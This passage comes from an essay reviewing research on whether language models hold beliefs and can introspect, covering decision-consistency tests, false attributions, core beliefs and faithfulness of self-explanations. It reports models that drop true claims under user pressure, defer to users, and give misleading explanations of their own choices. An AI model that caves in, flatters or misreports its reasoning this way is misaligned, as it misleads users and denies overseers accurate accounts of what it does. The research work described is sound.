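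Most of the decisions came in matched sets. In one version, the model could take a bet that won *r* points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if she didn't. If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected gain is *pr* − (1 − *p*), so the bet is worth taking when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). In another version, the instructions were to act if the probability was above that threshold. In a third, missing a case was described as *r* times as bad as a false alarm. A model that puts the probability at 15% should act in all three versions when *r* is 9 (a threshold of 10%) and in none when *r* is 4 (a threshold of 20%).

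Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. They estimated the number from the model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate for types of decision and subject areas they had not used to fit their method. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet.

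This is good evidence that capable models answer consistently across wordings and decisions. But it comes from single questions, so it doesn't show whether the answers would stay the same through a long conversation or an attempt to mislead the model about what it had said. It also doesn't show that one internal state produced all the answers, because sixteen separate habits that responded to the same symptoms in the same way would produce much the same pattern. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

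Researchers disagree about whether looking inside a model would settle whether it has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein recommended doing so in 2024, partly because bets may be a poor test of belief for a model, which cannot collect its winnings and may not care about them. But they had also found that this approach easily goes wrong. Other researchers had trained a program to read from a model's internal activity whether it took a sentence to be true. The program was right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but only 40% to 60% of the time once the set included sentences with "not" in them. Friedman and Duede argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that such methods are too fragile unless researchers ground them in the model's behavior. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein say they think belief involves both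 internal representations and tendencies to act. They argue that models have the representations, but leave open whether models have the tendencies. Smolin and Wilder's results are some evidence that models do, at least for simple decisions.

It is also unclear whether a belief would belong to the model or only to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had in its context. A fresh conversation therefore tests what a model tends to think, but may miss a view that the model reached by reasoning in another conversation. If researchers delete that reasoning before they make a false attribution, they may delete the view too.

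People defend some beliefs more firmly than others, but there is weaker evidence that models do. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose five claims that much other knowledge depends on, such as that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. A user then pressed each model to give them up, without offering evidence against them. The user sometimes appealed to friendship or argued that a model cannot really know anything. Every model eventually abandoned a claim or suspended judgement on it. Models from February 2026 resisted appeals to friendship better than those from October 2025, but still gave way to the philosophical arguments.

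Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not treat these claims as core beliefs. This conclusion is reasonable within limits, but they counted a model as giving way at a point in the conversation if it did so in just one of five attempts. They also didn't test people with the same script. Someone worn down by a philosopher may say she can't be certain the Earth is round and still book a round-the-world flight. The models had no later decision to make, so we can't tell whether they had changed their view or only what they said.

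### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A model can usually see its earlier answer, while a person has to remember hers, so a model that accepts a false attribution has less excuse. In a later part of his guessing-game study, Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the conversation, and the model assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9% when asked for it. But because the model can catch a false attribution just by reading the conversation, catching one is weaker evidence that it has a view about the patient. The earlier answer may not even be its own. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) points out that any model could take over another's conversation and carry on as if it had been there from the start.

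Training can also make models go along with users. This weakens the argument against belief, because a model may agree that the patient is ill even though whatever produced its first diagnosis hasn't changed. It also weakens the case for belief, because if the user has hinted at an answer, the model's agreement may reflect only what the user thinks. The best evidence comes from conversations in which the user has given no hint.

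Finally, a model continues whatever text someone places in its reply. If a researcher inserts a diagnosis and the model then argues for it, the model may only be continuing the text, so the argument is poor evidence that the model had no view of its own. Lindsey found signs that some models check inserted words against their earlier internal states, but they often fail to.

The same tendency can support the sceptic. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes models' beliefs as unstable and far more dependent on context than those of people or animals, partly because models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a few inserted words can produce the opposite diagnosis, the first diagnosis may also have depended on incidental wording. Researchers can check this by varying the parts of the conversation that carry no information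 about the patient. A belief about her kidneys should survive those changes, but new test results should be able to change it.

### Wrong reasons for real answers

Models also give false reasons for answers they did give. This mistake differs from defending someone else's answer, because nobody has misled the model about what it said.

Researchers can detect a false explanation by changing one detail of a question. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model judges a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and explains that staying late seems generous. The researchers then add the word "secretly" and ask again. If the model's judgement changes, the new word caused the change, and an accurate explanation should mention it.

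In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model explained its answer to a dilemma about whether to swerve, with pedestrians in danger. When the researchers switched the pedestrians' genders, the model chose to swerve, contrary to what its explanation implied. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of its own answer to the same question. The researchers had not falsely attributed an answer to either model.

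In the same study, a model's explanations still helped other models predict what it would do in related cases, and explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations can therefore be informative on average but fail to show what mattered in a particular case.

Models can also explain choices made for no reason. When Shkolnikov let chance decide the model's choice and then recorded that choice in the conversation, the model's explanations fitted whichever choice had come up. When he had supplied a reason in advance, the model gave that reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a model to explain itself may change the decision being explained.

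A false reason for a real answer is even weaker evidence against belief than a false attribution, because the model's answer is not in doubt. In the swerving dilemma, the explanation left out something that affected the model's decision. That mistake concerns introspection, or what the model can report about itself.

Comșa and Shanahan count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes something inside the model that helped cause the report. They asked Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model couldn't do. They think it was imitating what human writers say about their work.

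Comșa and Shanahan were more impressed when an older Gemini model judged its own temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a low temperature, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and concluded from this plain sentence that the setting was low. At a high temperature, it wrote about "love hidden in quivering scents" and concluded that the setting was high. They accept this as a minimal kind of introspection because the setting affected the sentence, which in turn led to the report. However, anyone reading the two sentences could have made the same guess. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that "lightweight" definitions like this leave out what is essential to introspection.

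A model can also detect something about its internal state and then describe it wrongly. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test on large open models. In this test, researchers add a concept to a model's internal activity and see whether the model can detect it. The models could often tell that something was unusual but not what it was, and they tended to name a common, concrete thing such as an apple. Naming the wrong concept therefore doesn't show that a model detected nothing.
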